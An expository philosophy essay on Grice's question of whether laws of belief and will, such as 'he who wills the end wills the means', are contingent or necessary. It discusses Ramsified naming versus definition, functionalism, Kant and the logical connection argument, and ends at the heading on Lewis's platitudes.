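# Are the laws of belief and will contingent or necessary? Grice's problem and Loar's functionalist answer

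## The principle, the case that seems to break it, and the distinctions needed

Folk psychology is the set of everyday principles people use to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs and desires. A man sees his neighbour running down the street, supposes that she wants to catch the 8.10 and thinks it is about to leave, and is satisfied with that explanation. Few people could state these principles, though one or two have become proverbs. The best known is "He who wills the end wills the means", and philosophers have argued since Kant about what kind of truth it is.

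The modern form of the argument comes from Paul Grice (1913–1988), who taught at Oxford until 1967 and then at Berkeley. He is best known for conversational implicature, the way speakers convey more than their words mean, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. He became president of the Pacific division of the American Philosophical Association in 1975, according to the British Academy's *Paul Grice*. In his presidential address, "Method in Philosophical Psychology", which appears in his collection *The Conception of Value*, he observed that we treat the proverb both as a condition on what counts as willing and as a law about how minds work.

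Brian Loar (1939–2014) was one of the philosophers who developed Grice's theory of meaning in more detail. The theory explains what words mean in terms of what speakers believe and intend, so it needs an account of belief and intention that does not depend on what words mean. Loar (1981) offered one in *Mind and Meaning*, and his answer to Grice's question builds on it.

The answer matters because it determines whether behaviour could count as evidence against the principle. If the principle is a law that might have been false, a person who wills an end but rejects the means is evidence against it. If it is a condition on willing, no such person can exist, and anyone who appears to be one has been ascribed the wrong aim or the wrong belief.

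### What the principle claims

Grice takes the proverb to mean that anyone who wills an end, and believes that some action of theirs is indispensable to it, wills that action. This means-end principle has the form "if W(x, E) and B(x, E only if x does M), then W(x, M)", where W stands for willing and B for believing.

"Wills" is partly a term of art here. Grice takes judging and willing as his two basic psychological states and hopes to explain believing and wanting in terms of them. In the ordinary sense of "want", a person can want to live in Lisbon and also want never to leave Leeds, without being confused. Most recent writers state the principle for intentions instead, since intending to do something commits a person to doing it in a way that wanting to does not.

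The agent has to believe that the action is indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and thinks that flying would get her there. She can refuse to fly without incoherence, because she may be planning to take a boat. The belief does not have to be true. Suppose someone intends to drink a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in the only bottle in the house for gin. The principle still implies that she wills to pour from that bottle.

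The end and the belief together imply only a further state of will, not an action. So a student who sets out for the library and finds it locked has not broken the principle. Deriving behaviour from the principle requires another assumption, roughly that people do what they will to do when nothing stops them.

Philosophers have found that even this is too loose to isolate a real clash. A dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, which will come anyway, but she must intend to use her instruments, because otherwise the tooth will stay where it is. A new doctoral student knows that she will one day have to intend to hand in the final paperwork, but she can form that intention later. So the clash arises only when a person intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends the means now, and does not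 intend the means. Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. That would make the principle hard to test by observation, since most apparent failures would turn out to be something else.

### Ana and the exam

Ana says that she wants above all to pass tomorrow's exam. She agrees that revising tonight is indispensable. Then she goes to the cinema.

Nobody drags her there, she is not ill, and she has no plan to open her notes when she gets home. The exam is tomorrow, so the revising cannot wait as the student's paperwork can. Nobody revises by accident, so she would have to intend it. And by saying "above all" she has ruled out, at least on her own word, the explanation that she wanted to see the film more. Still, all that an observer has to go on is two remarks and a trip to the cinema. That she wills to pass, and that she believes revision indispensable,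 are ascriptions made on the strength of the remarks, and there are several things one might do with them:

- The principle is false, and Ana is the counterexample.
- She does not really will to pass.
- She does not really believe that revision is indispensable.
- An exception clause covers her: the principle holds only other things being equal, and tonight they were not.
- She wills and believes just as she says, and is irrational.

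A serious proposal supports the reply that she does not really will to pass, though the reply can sound like an ad hoc way to rescue the principle. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe the idea that incoherent states of mind are hard to sustain in full awareness, because having such a state partly consists in being disposed to revise it when one notices the conflict. Their example is a person who believes that she must get on her bike now if she is to go shopping today, but does not intend to get on it. If she is fully aware of both facts and has no disposition to change anything, then arguably she does not intend to go shopping.

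This gives an observer something to look for. Suppose a friend meets Ana in the foyer and reminds her of what she said that afternoon. If she winces and goes home, or starts insisting that the exam will be easy, she plausibly had the aim all along and was avoiding thinking about the conflict. If she agrees with every word and buys popcorn, "I want above all to pass" seems to have expressed only a wish. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out, defenders of the proposal have trouble with akrasia, in which people knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. They must apparently deny either that a person can do this with full awareness or that it is irrational in the same way.

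The verdict on Ana's belief relies on the fact that belief usually falls short of certainty. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, a man believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do, but he also thinks there is a very small chance of getting there by bike. One might argue that he can rationally go on intending to arrive on time. Ana could be like him, agreeing that she has to revise but keeping a slight hope that the right questions will come up. The reply in the literature is that such a person has the goal of arriving on time, but perhaps not the intention. If that is right, the doubt about Ana's belief becomes a doubt about her will, and it may be hard to say whether we should stop ascribing the belief to her or the will.

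Adding an exception clause to the principle lets us keep both ascriptions. Many statements of folk psychology already include one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice gives a close relative of the means-end principle: a person who desires A, and believes that B will come about if A does, will desire B, other things being equal. The clause helps explain Ana's case only if we can identify something that interfered tonight, such as exhaustion or panic, and have evidence for it besides her going to the cinema.

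The remaining charge is irrationality. Someone who intends an end and believes a means to it is necessary, but doesn't intend that means, is a standard example of what Kiesewetter and Worsnip call structural irrationality, in which a person's states of mind don't fit together. Because the fault lies in the combination, Ana could restore coherence either by giving up on passing or by going home to revise. Two observers can also agree that she is incoherent even if one of them thinks the exam is a waste of time.

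Anyone who gives this verdict must accept everything that the first one needs. If Ana wills the end, believes the means indispensable and does not will the means, then not everyone who wills an end and believes a means indispensable to it wills that means. People who call her irrational and keep the principle must therefore treat it as a standard for minds, not as an exceptionless description of them. A standard still holds when someone violates it, but it must be possible to violate, and Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), doubts that any version of the means-end norm qualifies. He sets two conditions on a satisfactory norm, reasonable expectation and possible violation, and finds readings that meet one or the other but none that meets both. If the principle is read as a condition on willing, for example, nobody can violate it, so Ana cannot be irrational for violating it.

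### Three distinctions

Philosophers have often used "necessary", "analytic" and "a priori" interchangeably, but the question about the means-end principle is hard to state without distinguishing them.

A necessary truth could not have been false, while a contingent truth could have been. It is necessary that a square table has four corners, but contingent that Ana's exam falls on a Tuesday, since the university might have chosen Wednesday. The distinction concerns how things could have been, regardless of what anyone knows about them or what words anyone uses.

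An analytic truth is true because of the meanings of its words alone, while a synthetic truth also depends on how the world is. W. V. Quine held that this distinction was an illusion. Grice and Peter Strawson defended it by comparing two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old. If we hear that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we do not believe it, but we know what would change our minds. If we hear that the child is an adult, no investigation could convince us, and we conclude that the speaker is using "adult" in a new sense or saying nothing at all. So "no three-year-old is an adult" is analytic, while "no three-year-old understands the theory of types" is synthetic, however confident we are of it.

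One can try the same test on this description of Ana: "She is set on passing, she is sure that she can't pass without revising tonight, and she has no intention of revising." Hearing this is somewhat like hearing about the infant logician and somewhat like hearing about the infant adult. Levine illustrates the difficulty with a comparison in *Consciousness and Meaning*, his review of Loar's collected essays of that name. It is plausible that nobody can have beliefs about bachelors without believing that bachelors are unmarried, but not that one must also share other people's views about how bachelors live. The line between what belongs to the concept and what people have merely learned about the world falls somewhere between these two cases, and Levine remarks that it is notoriously hard to draw. The means-end principle might fall on either side of it.

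The third distinction concerns how we can find something out. We can know a truth a priori if we can know it without relying on observation for evidence. For example, we can work out by reasoning alone that if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Ana is taller than Carla. But to learn how tall Ana is, somebody has to measure her.

If Saul Kripke is right, "water is H₂O" is necessary even though it is synthetic and known from experience. Chemists discovered it by experiment, and a person could understand the word "water" without having heard of hydrogen. But suppose we imagine a lake of clear, drinkable liquid made of something else. On Kripke's view, we have imagined a liquid that resembles water, not water with a different composition. Loar later relied on the same idea that a truth can be necessary without being knowable a priori. In his work on consciousness, as Levine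 explains, the physical facts about a person necessitate the facts about her experience, though nobody could deduce the facts about her experience from the physical facts by reflecting on concepts.

So there are more positions on the means-end principle than Grice's two descriptions suggest. A philosopher can think it necessary without claiming that it is true by definition, and the principles of folk psychology need not all have the same status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice includes among them the principle that a person who stares at a coloured surface and then at a white one will, other things being equal, have an after-image. If somebody reported no after-image, we would take it as a surprising fact about his eyes, and would not conclude that he had never really stared at the coloured surface. That principle looks entirely contingent. The means-end principle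 is odd because we do not react to Ana in quite this way.

### Functional roles and what fills them

Loar's answer rests on the idea of a functional role, which isn't specific to mental states. A state's functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, other states and behaviour. For example, when a room falls below 20 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 enters a state we can label "too cold". In that state it closes a circuit and the boiler fires, and the state ends when the room is warm again. Other states matter even in a thermostat, since a reading of 18 degrees fires the boiler when the dial is at 20 but not when it is at 15.

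In an old thermostat, the bend in a strip of two metals plays the role: the strip bends as it cools until it touches a contact. In a new one, a voltage in a chip plays it. Each is a realiser, the physical state that occupies the role in a particular device. The functional state is being "too cold". The two thermostats share this state because we pick it out by its role and not by what it is made of. The same bend in the same kind of strip could also set off a freezer alarm, where it would realise a different functional state because it would have different effects.

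Functionalists hold that believing and willing are states defined by their causal roles. On this view, a condition of Ana's brain counts as her willing that she pass because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause together with her beliefs. A creature with a quite different brain, or no brain at all, could be in the same state if something in it played the same role.

Suppose the room is at 12 degrees, the dial is at 20 and the boiler is cold. The strip may have jammed, so that the thermostat never went into the "too cold" state, or the thermostat may have gone into that state but a wire to the boiler has come loose. An engineer can find out which by taking off the cover, because she knows what each part is supposed to do. We can't do this with Ana, because we don't know which condition of her brain would be her willing to pass. If we have to identify that condition by its effects,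 then whether she spends the evening revising is part of the evidence that she is in it.

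## Grice's problem and his two ways of defining belief and will

If we have to identify Ana's states by their effects, we might define them by their effects on her behaviour. Philosophical behaviourists did this, holding that to believe or want something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Grice opens his address by trying their approach on belief and then on wanting.

### The circle

A definition of belief as a disposition to act has to mention what the believer wants. Suppose Ben believes that the bridge is closed. If he wants to catch a train on the far side of the river, he will look for another way across, but if he wants an excuse for missing it, he will stay at home. Both are ways of acting as if the bridge were closed, so believing that p can't be defined simply as being disposed to act as if p were true. Instead, x believes that p if and only if, whenever x wants some end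 E, x is disposed to act in ways that will achieve E if p is true, rather than in ways that will achieve E if p is false.

This is still wrong, because people make mistakes about how to get what they want. Suppose that when the bridge is closed the only way across is a ferry, and Ben has never heard of it. He believes that the bridge is closed and wants to catch his train, but he does not go to the ferry. He may even set off for the tunnel, unaware that the council always closes it along with the bridge, so that his route will get him to his train only if the bridge is open. To count Ben as believing that the bridge is closed, we have to say that he is disposed to act in ways that he *believes* will get him what he wants if it is closed. The definition of belief now contains both wanting and belief.

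Defining wanting raises a similar problem. Suppose we say that x wants E just in case x is disposed to act in ways that will bring E about. Ben wants to catch his train but is walking towards a tunnel that he doesn't know is closed, so again we need "ways that x believes will bring E about". He may also want to catch the train but stay at home, because his daughter is ill and he wants even more to be with her. To allow for this, we have to add that x wants nothing that conflicts with E more than x wants E. The definition of wanting then includes both belief and wanting itself.

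Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, reports that philosophers generally agree this circularity is vicious and widely regard behaviourism as outdated. Grice, however, notices that both definitions rely on some form of "He who wills the end wills the means", since each assumes that people pursue what they believe to be the means to their ends. Perhaps, then, we should start from this principle and derive the concepts from it.

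### Laws in place of definitions

Grice proposes to define belief and wanting together, by stating the laws that connect them with each other and with behaviour. Philosophers call this implicit definition. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 show why it need not be circular. Neither can be solved for x without mentioning y, but together they fix x as 7 and y as 3. Implicit definition keeps behaviourism's attractive idea of explaining psychological concepts by relating them to behaviour. Grice leaves open whether one could later build a new sort of explicit definition on the laws.

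The laws belong to a psychological theory, which for Grice is one that explains behaviour in a different way from physiology or any other theory it presupposes. Since the aim is to explain our ordinary concepts, the theory has to be folk psychology, the theory that underlies our ordinary talk. It need not be structured like a professional science or even be correct, though Grice hopes that its central parts would be true when interpreted within a good professional theory.

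He sees an immediate objection. On this approach, we are justified in ascribing a desire to someone because the ascription helps to explain what she does. But people seem to have privileged access to their own beliefs and desires, and perhaps they cannot be mistaken about some of them. When Ana says that she wants above all to pass, she is not offering a theory of her own behaviour. Grice lists this as a separate problem that his account has to solve.

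The problem that concerns us comes from the laws themselves. If they define belief and will, are they contingent or not?

### Two attitudes to one principle

Suppose Ana believes that revising tonight is indispensable to passing, but refuses to revise. We may feel that her refusal counts decisively against saying that she wills to pass. We feel this without having surveyed students to find out how often those who will the end also will the means they think indispensable. We are therefore treating the principle that they do so as a necessary truth, one that limits what we can properly call willing.

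But the principle also seems to describe how our minds work. When a person's will is fixed on one thing, and she comes to believe that another is indispensable to it, her will becomes fixed on the other thing too. That sounds like a psychological mechanism, which might have worked differently. On this view, the principle is a law of psychology and therefore a contingent truth.

Grice asks how to explain this ambivalence and, if possible, resolve it, without rejecting the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths altogether. He and Strawson had defended that distinction against Quine, who thought it an illusion. Grice therefore could not rely on Quine's view to say that the principle is just a belief we would be very reluctant to give up, and that there is no further question about its status.

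Grice asks whether the laws are contingent or necessary but states the condition in terms of analyticity, as if the contingent/necessary distinction coincided with the analytic/synthetic one. The two may not coincide, and this will matter when we test his answer.

### Naming a state and defining one

Grice's answer uses a technique that Frank Ramsey devised for scientific theories. We write out the whole theory, replace each of its special terms with a variable, and claim that something satisfies the result. Let L(J, V) be the conjunction of all the psychological laws, with the variables J and V in place of "judging" and "willing". People judge and will particular things, so a full theory would need a separate state for each content, but Grice ignores this for simplicity. He also leaves open whether J and V range over properties, sets or something else. We can call whatever they range over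 states.

There are now two ways to bring back the ordinary words. Ramsified naming goes like this:

- Exactly one pair of states J and V is such that L(J, V). Let us call J "judging" and V "willing".

Ramsified definition looks very similar:

- x judges if and only if there are states J and V such that L(J, V), and x is in J.
- x wills if and only if there are states J and V such that L(J, V), and x is in V.

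Naming requires the claim that only one pair fits. The equations x + y = 10 and xy = 21 have two solutions (x = 3, y = 7 and x = 7, y = 3), so saying "let x be called Fred" does not name a number. The definition does not need the uniqueness claim, because it requires only that the subject be in some state that fits.

Neither formula is circular, because L does not contain "judges" or "wills". Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that in David Lewis's version of this method, mental terms drop out of the definitions while terms for inputs and outputs stay. Likewise, words for what people do, such as "hollers" or "revises", remain in L with their ordinary meanings.

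Grice does not contradict himself by giving up explicit definitions of belief and then offering one. The definitions he abandons try to define belief by listing dispositions to act. The one he arrives at also includes the claim that some state obeys certain laws, which a behaviourist's list never did. Bealer (1978), in *An inconsistency in functionalism*, does charge functionalists generally with inconsistency. As Bealer describes them, they deny that mental terms can be given ordinary definitions in physiological terms and then offer functional definitions in those same terms.

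He illustrates the difference between naming and definition with a deliberately unrealistic theory whose only law is that anyone in state P hollers. With Ramsified naming, we say that there is just one state P such that anyone in P hollers, and we call it "pain". If that state is a certain pattern of nerve firing, then "pain" names that pattern. Everyone who has the pattern in fact hollers, but if nerves and voice had been connected differently, people could have had it and kept quiet. So "anyone who is in pain hollers" is contingent.

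Under a Ramsified definition, x is in pain if and only if there is a state P such that anyone in P hollers, and x is in P. If Ben is in pain, then by this definition he is in a state such that anyone in it hollers, so he hollers. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about how people are built, so "anyone who is in pain hollers" is not contingent. Whether anyone is ever in pain is still contingent, because there might have been no such state.

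Grice suggests that we feel ambivalent about psychological principles because these procedures differ only slightly. If we fail to distinguish them, we are drawn to both. He adds that this explains the ambivalence without resolving it. To resolve it, we would need a reason to prefer one procedure to the other.

Even as an explanation, Grice's account is incomplete. Both procedures treat every law in L alike, so if L included the law about after-images, we would feel as ambivalent about it as we do about the law about means and ends. We don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Grice, as revised in 2026, describes only his principles about desire as arguably part of what desire is. So someone has to decide which laws go into L before Grice's explanation can start, and he treats that choice as a further problem.

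### Why Grice leans towards definition

He looks for a reason by asking whether the states could be physical. Some physicalists combine Ramsified naming with the claim that judging is one physiological property and willing another. Grice objects that this makes a philosophical thesis depend on what physiologists discover, and he doubts that their discoveries will support it. Because organisms adapt, two members of one species may develop different physical systems under different pressures, and so may a single animal at different times of its life. A property that accompanies judging in one system may accompany something else in another, or nothing psychological at all. We could then say at most that a particular property is sufficient, and perhaps necessary, for judging within a particular kind of system.

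Functionalists often use such variation to argue against the thesis that mental states are identical with brain states. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism, some philosophers have more recently defended the thesis by arguing that it is less restrictive than functionalists assume.

This kind of variation is also a problem for Ramsified definition as Grice writes it. The problem doesn't arise with the hollering law, which mentions only one state. The means-end principle connects two states, and the definition lets a person qualify for each separately. Suppose Ana's brain contains two systems, each with its own states of judging and willing, and each obeys the means-end principle internally. She judges in one system that revising is indispensable to passing, and she wills in the other to pass. By the definition she both judges and wills, but neither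 system contains the combination that would lead her to will to revise. She would be a counterexample to a principle that the definition was supposed to make necessary.

We can fix this by requiring that the judging and the willing come from the same pair of states, and by reading L as a set of laws about creatures with a particular kind of system. The means-end principle then follows from the definition, provided that L includes it. A person whose judgements and aims belonged to separate systems would have two sets of attitudes, each coherent, and we would have to ask which set we meant when we said that Ana wants to pass.

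Grice's other reason concerns identity. If Ana's examiner is the tallest woman in Leeds, whatever is true of the examiner is true of the tallest woman in Leeds. Grice thinks the main purpose of the notion of identity is to license such transfers. Suppose that at noon Smith judges, on insufficient evidence, that people are out to get him. If his judging is identical with the condition of his brain at noon, then that condition is a case of judging something on insufficient evidence, which Grice finds hard to say. The same problem arises whether the physicalist identifies judging with a list of alternative properties, relativises identity to kinds of system, or identifies only particular events such as Smith's judgement at noon.

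A physicalist can answer that some contexts block transfers even between identical things. Ben may believe that his examiner is strict without believing that the tallest woman in Leeds is strict, because he does not know they are the same person. Grice thinks that anyone who defends an identity but keeps refusing the transfers it permits begins to look silly.

The argument counts against naming because naming claims that only one pair of states obeys the laws. Suppose physiologists found a brain state that always accompanied judging, and another that always accompanied willing, so that this pair obeyed all the laws too. The brain states and the psychological states would then have to be the same. Grice does not expect such a discovery, but with naming he would have no guarantee against it. He is inclined to think he has a guarantee, though he admits he cannot produce it, so he is inclined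 to prefer definition.

The argument about Smith may not support even this modest conclusion. Grice relies on how odd it sounds to call a brain state a judgement on insufficient evidence, yet he had criticised J. L. Austin for this kind of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Austin noticed that it is usually inappropriate to call an ordinary action either voluntary or involuntary, and concluded that such actions are neither. Grice replied that a remark can be inappropriate for reasons other than falsehood. "I washed my hair in a compound of hydrogen and oxygen" sounds odd but may well be true. To show that the remark about Smith's brain is false and not merely odd, Grice would need the general theory of categories that he hopes for but does not have.

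Grice had no great wish to settle whether psychological states are identical to physical states. In his view, philosophical psychology needs only the assumption that the two are correlated, and whether correlation amounts to identity is a question for the theory of identity. He also did not share the physicalist's desire to get rid of souls and purely mental events. He said his taste was for "keeping open house" for entities of every sort, as long as "they help with the housework".

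In *Self-Consciousness* (1997), Bealer raises an objection to functional definitions. Suppose a woman is thinking of Paris and is aware that she is. A psychological theory's laws about this kind of awareness will mention thinking twice, once as the state she is in and once as part of what she is aware of. Ramsification replaces both mentions with a variable. As *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness* (2000) summarises the objection, the theory then gives her awareness the wrong content, namely that she has F, the physical property that plays the role of thinking of Paris in her. She has probably never heard of F. The objection is awkward given Grice's reason for preferring definition, which was that he did not want to identify his judging with a state of his brain. If Bealer is right, the definition makes a state of the woman's brain what she is aware of when she is aware of her own thinking.

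The objection is strongest when the variables range only over physical properties. Grice was willing to admit many kinds of entities, so he could let the variables range over mental properties too. But then he could no longer claim to have explained mental states in terms that do not already assume them.

### Can a contingent principle be known without observation?

Kripke argued that some contingent truths are knowable a priori. Suppose somebody introduces "one metre" as a name for the length that a certain stick has at a certain moment. He can know without measuring the stick that it is one metre long at that moment. Yet it might have had a different length then, if someone had heated it first. Ramsified naming also introduces a name by describing what it names, so one might expect "anyone in pain hollers" to be contingent but knowable a priori too.

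The man with the stick can see that he has a stick, but only observation could show that there is exactly one state such that anyone in it hollers. He could know a priori only the conditional that if there is exactly one such state, then anyone in pain hollers. *Grice on Ramsification* (Speranza, 2010) recounts how Rudolf Carnap used conditionals like this. Carnap divided a theory into a Ramsey sentence and a conditional. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that something satisfies the theory, and it carries the theory's factual content. The conditional, which Carnap held to be analytic, is that if anything satisfies the theory, the things named by its terms do.

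With Ramsified naming, however, that conditional is contingent. Suppose "pain" names a certain nerve pattern because it is the only state that makes everyone in it holler. A different pattern could have been the only one that made people holler, while the one we call pain left them silent. The conditional would then have been false, even though we know it is true just from how we introduced the word "pain".

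This suggests an explanation of the ambivalence, one that Grice does not consider. People who had introduced "willing" by naming, and who never doubted that some unique pair of states obeyed the laws, would see no need to check the means-end principle. They would still be right to think that minds might have worked differently. They could hold both attitudes without confusing naming with definition, because the first is about how they knew the principle and the second is about whether it could have been false.

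Still, naming fits pain better than it fits the will. If a surgeon could cut the connection between toothache and hollering, the patient would still have the toothache but would no longer holler because of it. Now suppose the surgeon could alter Ana's brain so that the state that now makes her look for ways to pass no longer made her do anything, whatever she believed passing required. If "willing" simply names that state, Ana would still will to pass as firmly as before. That is hard to accept, because nothing about her would amount to having that aim any more. So Grice may be right to prefer definition for the will, but his example is about pain, where definition is less plausible than naming.

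### Does the definition turn into behaviourism?

Under the definition, a person is in pain if they are in some state such that anyone in it hollers. Hollering is itself such a state, so everyone who hollers is in pain, including fans cheering at a football match. Since we have already seen that everyone in pain hollers, people are in pain exactly when they are hollering. This view is cruder than any behaviourist's, since behaviourists at least appealed to dispositions.

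Naming fails for the same reason. Hollering loudly and hollering in the bath are also states such that anyone in them hollers, so there is more than one such state, and "pain" has not been given to any of them. *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness* contains a similar example about seeing. Its miniature theory has one law, which connects being near George with George's seeing the thing near him. When we replace "sees" with a variable, the relation of being near makes the result true, so the theory leaves open that being near something is seeing it. Like Grice's example, this one only illustrates the procedure, and one might hope that a richer theory would not have this fault.

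Adding a law about inputs does not solve this problem. Suppose the theory also includes the law that anyone who touches a hot stove is in P. If both laws are true, then anyone who touches a hot stove hollers, so hollering still satisfies everything we have said about P. A better repair is to require that P *cause* the hollering, which rules out hollering because it does not cause itself.

Yet this may not take us far from behaviourism. Schlosser notes that the standard way out of the behaviourist's circle is to use Ramsey sentences, which philosophers usually regard as the functionalist's solution. He argues that behaviourists can use Ramsey sentences too, if they are allowed to speak of the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever in a person makes her disposed to act as she does. "Some state that causes hollering" describes such a causal basis. With only one law, a behaviourist could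 accept Grice's definition of pain, once it included the causal requirement, and think it vindicated his view.

Replacing the toy law with the means-end principle does not, on its own, rule out the behaviourist's reading either. Let "x judges that p" mean simply that p is the case, and "x wills E" mean that x brings E about. The principle then becomes "if x brings E about, and E comes about only if x does M, then x does M", which could not be false. For example, if a river floods a valley, and the valley floods only if the river bursts its banks, then the river bursts its banks. If the means-end principle were the only law in the definition, the river would count as willing to burst its banks and judging that it had to.

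Even if we add the law that people do what they will when nothing stops them, the river still satisfies the laws, since what it "wills" is whatever it does. To exclude it, we need laws that allow judgements to be false and the will to fail. For example, Ben judges that the tunnel is open when it is closed, and the student wills to enter the library but finds it locked. A theory that explains such cases cannot treat judging something as its being true, or willing something as doing it. So the means-end principle can help to define the will only as part of a larger theory, and much of the definition comes from laws about perception, error and obstruction that no proverb states.

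### One exception

Suppose a good candidate for pain is a nerve state, S, that has caused hollering in everyone who has ever been in it except Sam. He was once in S at the dentist's and kept quiet, so "Anyone in S hollers" is false. If no other state fits, there is no state for "pain" to name, and nobody has ever been in pain. Ramsified definition has the same result, because it too requires a state such that anyone in it hollers.

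We might try to save the other sufferers with a narrower state, being in S and not being Sam. Everyone in that state hollers. The other sufferers then count as being in pain, but Sam does not, and he is the person at the dentist's we should least want to exclude. And if we allow states like that one, we must also allow being in S, not being Sam and having red hair, so there is no longer a unique state to name.

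Naming copes no better with Sam, even though it leaves the law contingent. It allows that people could have been in pain without hollering if circumstances had been different, but not that anyone actually is, because "pain" names a state only if everyone who is actually in that state hollers.

The same holds for Ana. If the means-end principle belongs to L and has no exceptions, an observer cannot report under either procedure that she wills to pass, believes that revising is indispensable, and does not will to revise. Such a person is impossible under definition. She is possible under naming, but if she existed, the pair of states we had tried to name would not obey the laws, and unless some other pair did, nobody would will anything. We don't expect an ordinary law of psychology to work this way. For example, if one person stared at something and saw no after-image, we would not doubt that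 anybody ever stares at things.

One way to avoid the result is to require only that the states come close to obeying the laws, as Lewis did for theoretical terms in general. Grice instead weakens the laws, suggesting that those which determine psychological concepts hold only other things being equal. Sam's determination to keep quiet might then count as interference, and S could still obey the law.

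## The view that the principles are true by definition

Instead of weakening the means-end principle to deal with Ana, we can keep it as strong as it was and accept what it implies about her. If she refuses to do what she believes passing requires, she only wishes to pass and does not will it. Many people wish they spoke Italian in the same way.

Suppose a man announces that he is going to swim the Channel next summer. He agrees that nobody can do this without training in cold water, and he lives beside the sea, but he never goes in. His friends will conclude that he only liked the idea, rather than that he willed the swim but failed to will the training. Someone who wills an end is prepared to act on it, and the proverb that whoever wills the end wills the means only spells out what being prepared involves. On this view the principle is necessary because it is analytic, and nobody needs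 to survey people to establish it.

### Kant's claim and his parenthesis

The classic statement of this view is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his control, and that this proposition is analytic as far as willing is concerned. For Kant, a proposition is analytic if the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate. He argues that to will something is to think of it as an effect that I will produce, and that thinking of myself as producing it includes thinking of myself as using means.

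Kant does not claim that truths about which means lead to which ends are analytic. We have to learn from geometry that the way to bisect a line is to draw two arcs from its endpoints. But if I know that only the arcs will do it, and I "completely will" to bisect the line, then it is analytic that I also will to draw the arcs. Kant's reason is that representing the effect as something I can produce in this way is entirely the same as representing myself as acting in this way.

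This argument has a gap. If Kant is right, willing to bisect the line includes willing to do whatever bisecting it takes, but it does not yet include willing to draw arcs. For that, I have to combine my aim with my belief that bisecting the line takes arcs. Someone can resolve on Monday to do whatever her doctor's letter says, read in it on Tuesday that she should see a dentist, and not yet have connected the two. Connecting them usually takes only a moment, but whether it happens looks like a fact about how her mind works, and that is what made the principle seem contingent in Grice's problem.

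Kant also qualifies his claim in a parenthesis, saying that whoever wills the end wills the means "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Most commentators think that this restricts the claim to people whom reason governs. On this reading, it is analytic only that a person wills the means to her ends to the extent that she is rational. Ana can will to pass without willing to revise, because reason does not govern what she does tonight. The reading suits the context, since Kant is explaining how reason can command us to take the means to our ends. He holds that a perfectly good will needs no commands, because it already conforms to reason. If nobody who had an end could fail to will the means, the rest of us would not need this command either. But on this reading Kant no longer supports the verdict that Ana only wishes to pass, and his principle becomes a norm of means-end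 coherence.

A minority reading keeps the verdict. Using reason includes finding out what leads to what, so the parenthesis may exclude only people who do not know the means. Ana knows the means, so on this reading she cannot will to pass without willing to revise. When Kant restates his claim using the arcs, he mentions knowledge of the means instead of reason's influence, which supports this reading. However, he also adds the word "completely". If it is possible to will something incompletely, Ana may be doing so, and then the principle does not apply to her. And unless we can tell whether someone wills an end completely without checking whether they take the means, the word makes the principle empty, because no case could count against it.

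### The logical connection argument

If the principle is true by definition, it may seem that our wants cannot cause our actions. A. I. Melden drew this conclusion in *Free Action* (1961), and several other philosophers of the period agreed. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, sets out the argument with two premises:

- There is a conceptual connection between having certain wants and beliefs and acting on them.
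- The connection between a cause and its effect is always contingent.

It follows that wants and beliefs do not cause actions. When we say that Ana went to the cinema because she wanted to see the film, we are giving an account in which her going makes sense, rather than stating what caused her to go.

The best evidence for the first premise is how we treat people who don't do what we expect. Suppose someone doesn't even form the intention we would expect given her strongest want and her beliefs, though she has not misunderstood her circumstances, forgotten the time or changed her plans. As Sayre-McCord observes, we take this as proof that we were wrong about the want or the belief. We then revise our account of her by adding a peculiar fear, a strange attachment or a false belief. In extreme cases, we may suppose she believes she is Napoleon. If even that doesn't help, we stop ascribing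 wants and beliefs to her at all, rather than conclude that she has wants and beliefs that fail to combine to produce an intention.

We often ascribe wants to explain something a person did once and will never do again, so prediction cannot be our only purpose. This counts against the reply that we stop ascribing wants and beliefs to her only because doing so no longer helps us predict what she will do. Sayre-McCord concludes that having wants and beliefs requires a weak sort of rationality. The wants may be self-destructive and the beliefs absurd, but they must work together to produce action.

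Even so, the conclusion that wants cause nothing is hard to accept. In one of his examples, Isolde wants to be alone with Tristan and believes that the best way to do this is to leave her room unnoticed. Suppose something sweeps her away in the night and nobody notices. Her departure fits what she wanted and believed, but she did not leave because of that want and belief. To distinguish a want that a person merely has from one she acts on, it seems we have to say that the second caused what she did.

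Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a causal link holds between events however we describe them, whereas a logical link holds between descriptions. Suppose Ben's toast burned this morning and set off the smoke alarm. We can describe the burning of the toast as "the event that set off the alarm". If there was exactly one such event, it is trivially true that the event that set off the alarm set off the alarm, but the burning still caused the alarm to go off. In the same way, Ana's coming to want to see the film can have caused her to go, even if describing it as a want links it to going by definition.

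This defeats the argument, but it leaves a difficulty about explanation, which, unlike causation, depends on how we describe things. Saying that the alarm was set off by the event that set it off doesn't explain why it went off. If calling something a want to see the film is no more informative than that, Ana's want could cause her to go without explaining why she went.

### Lewis's platitudes

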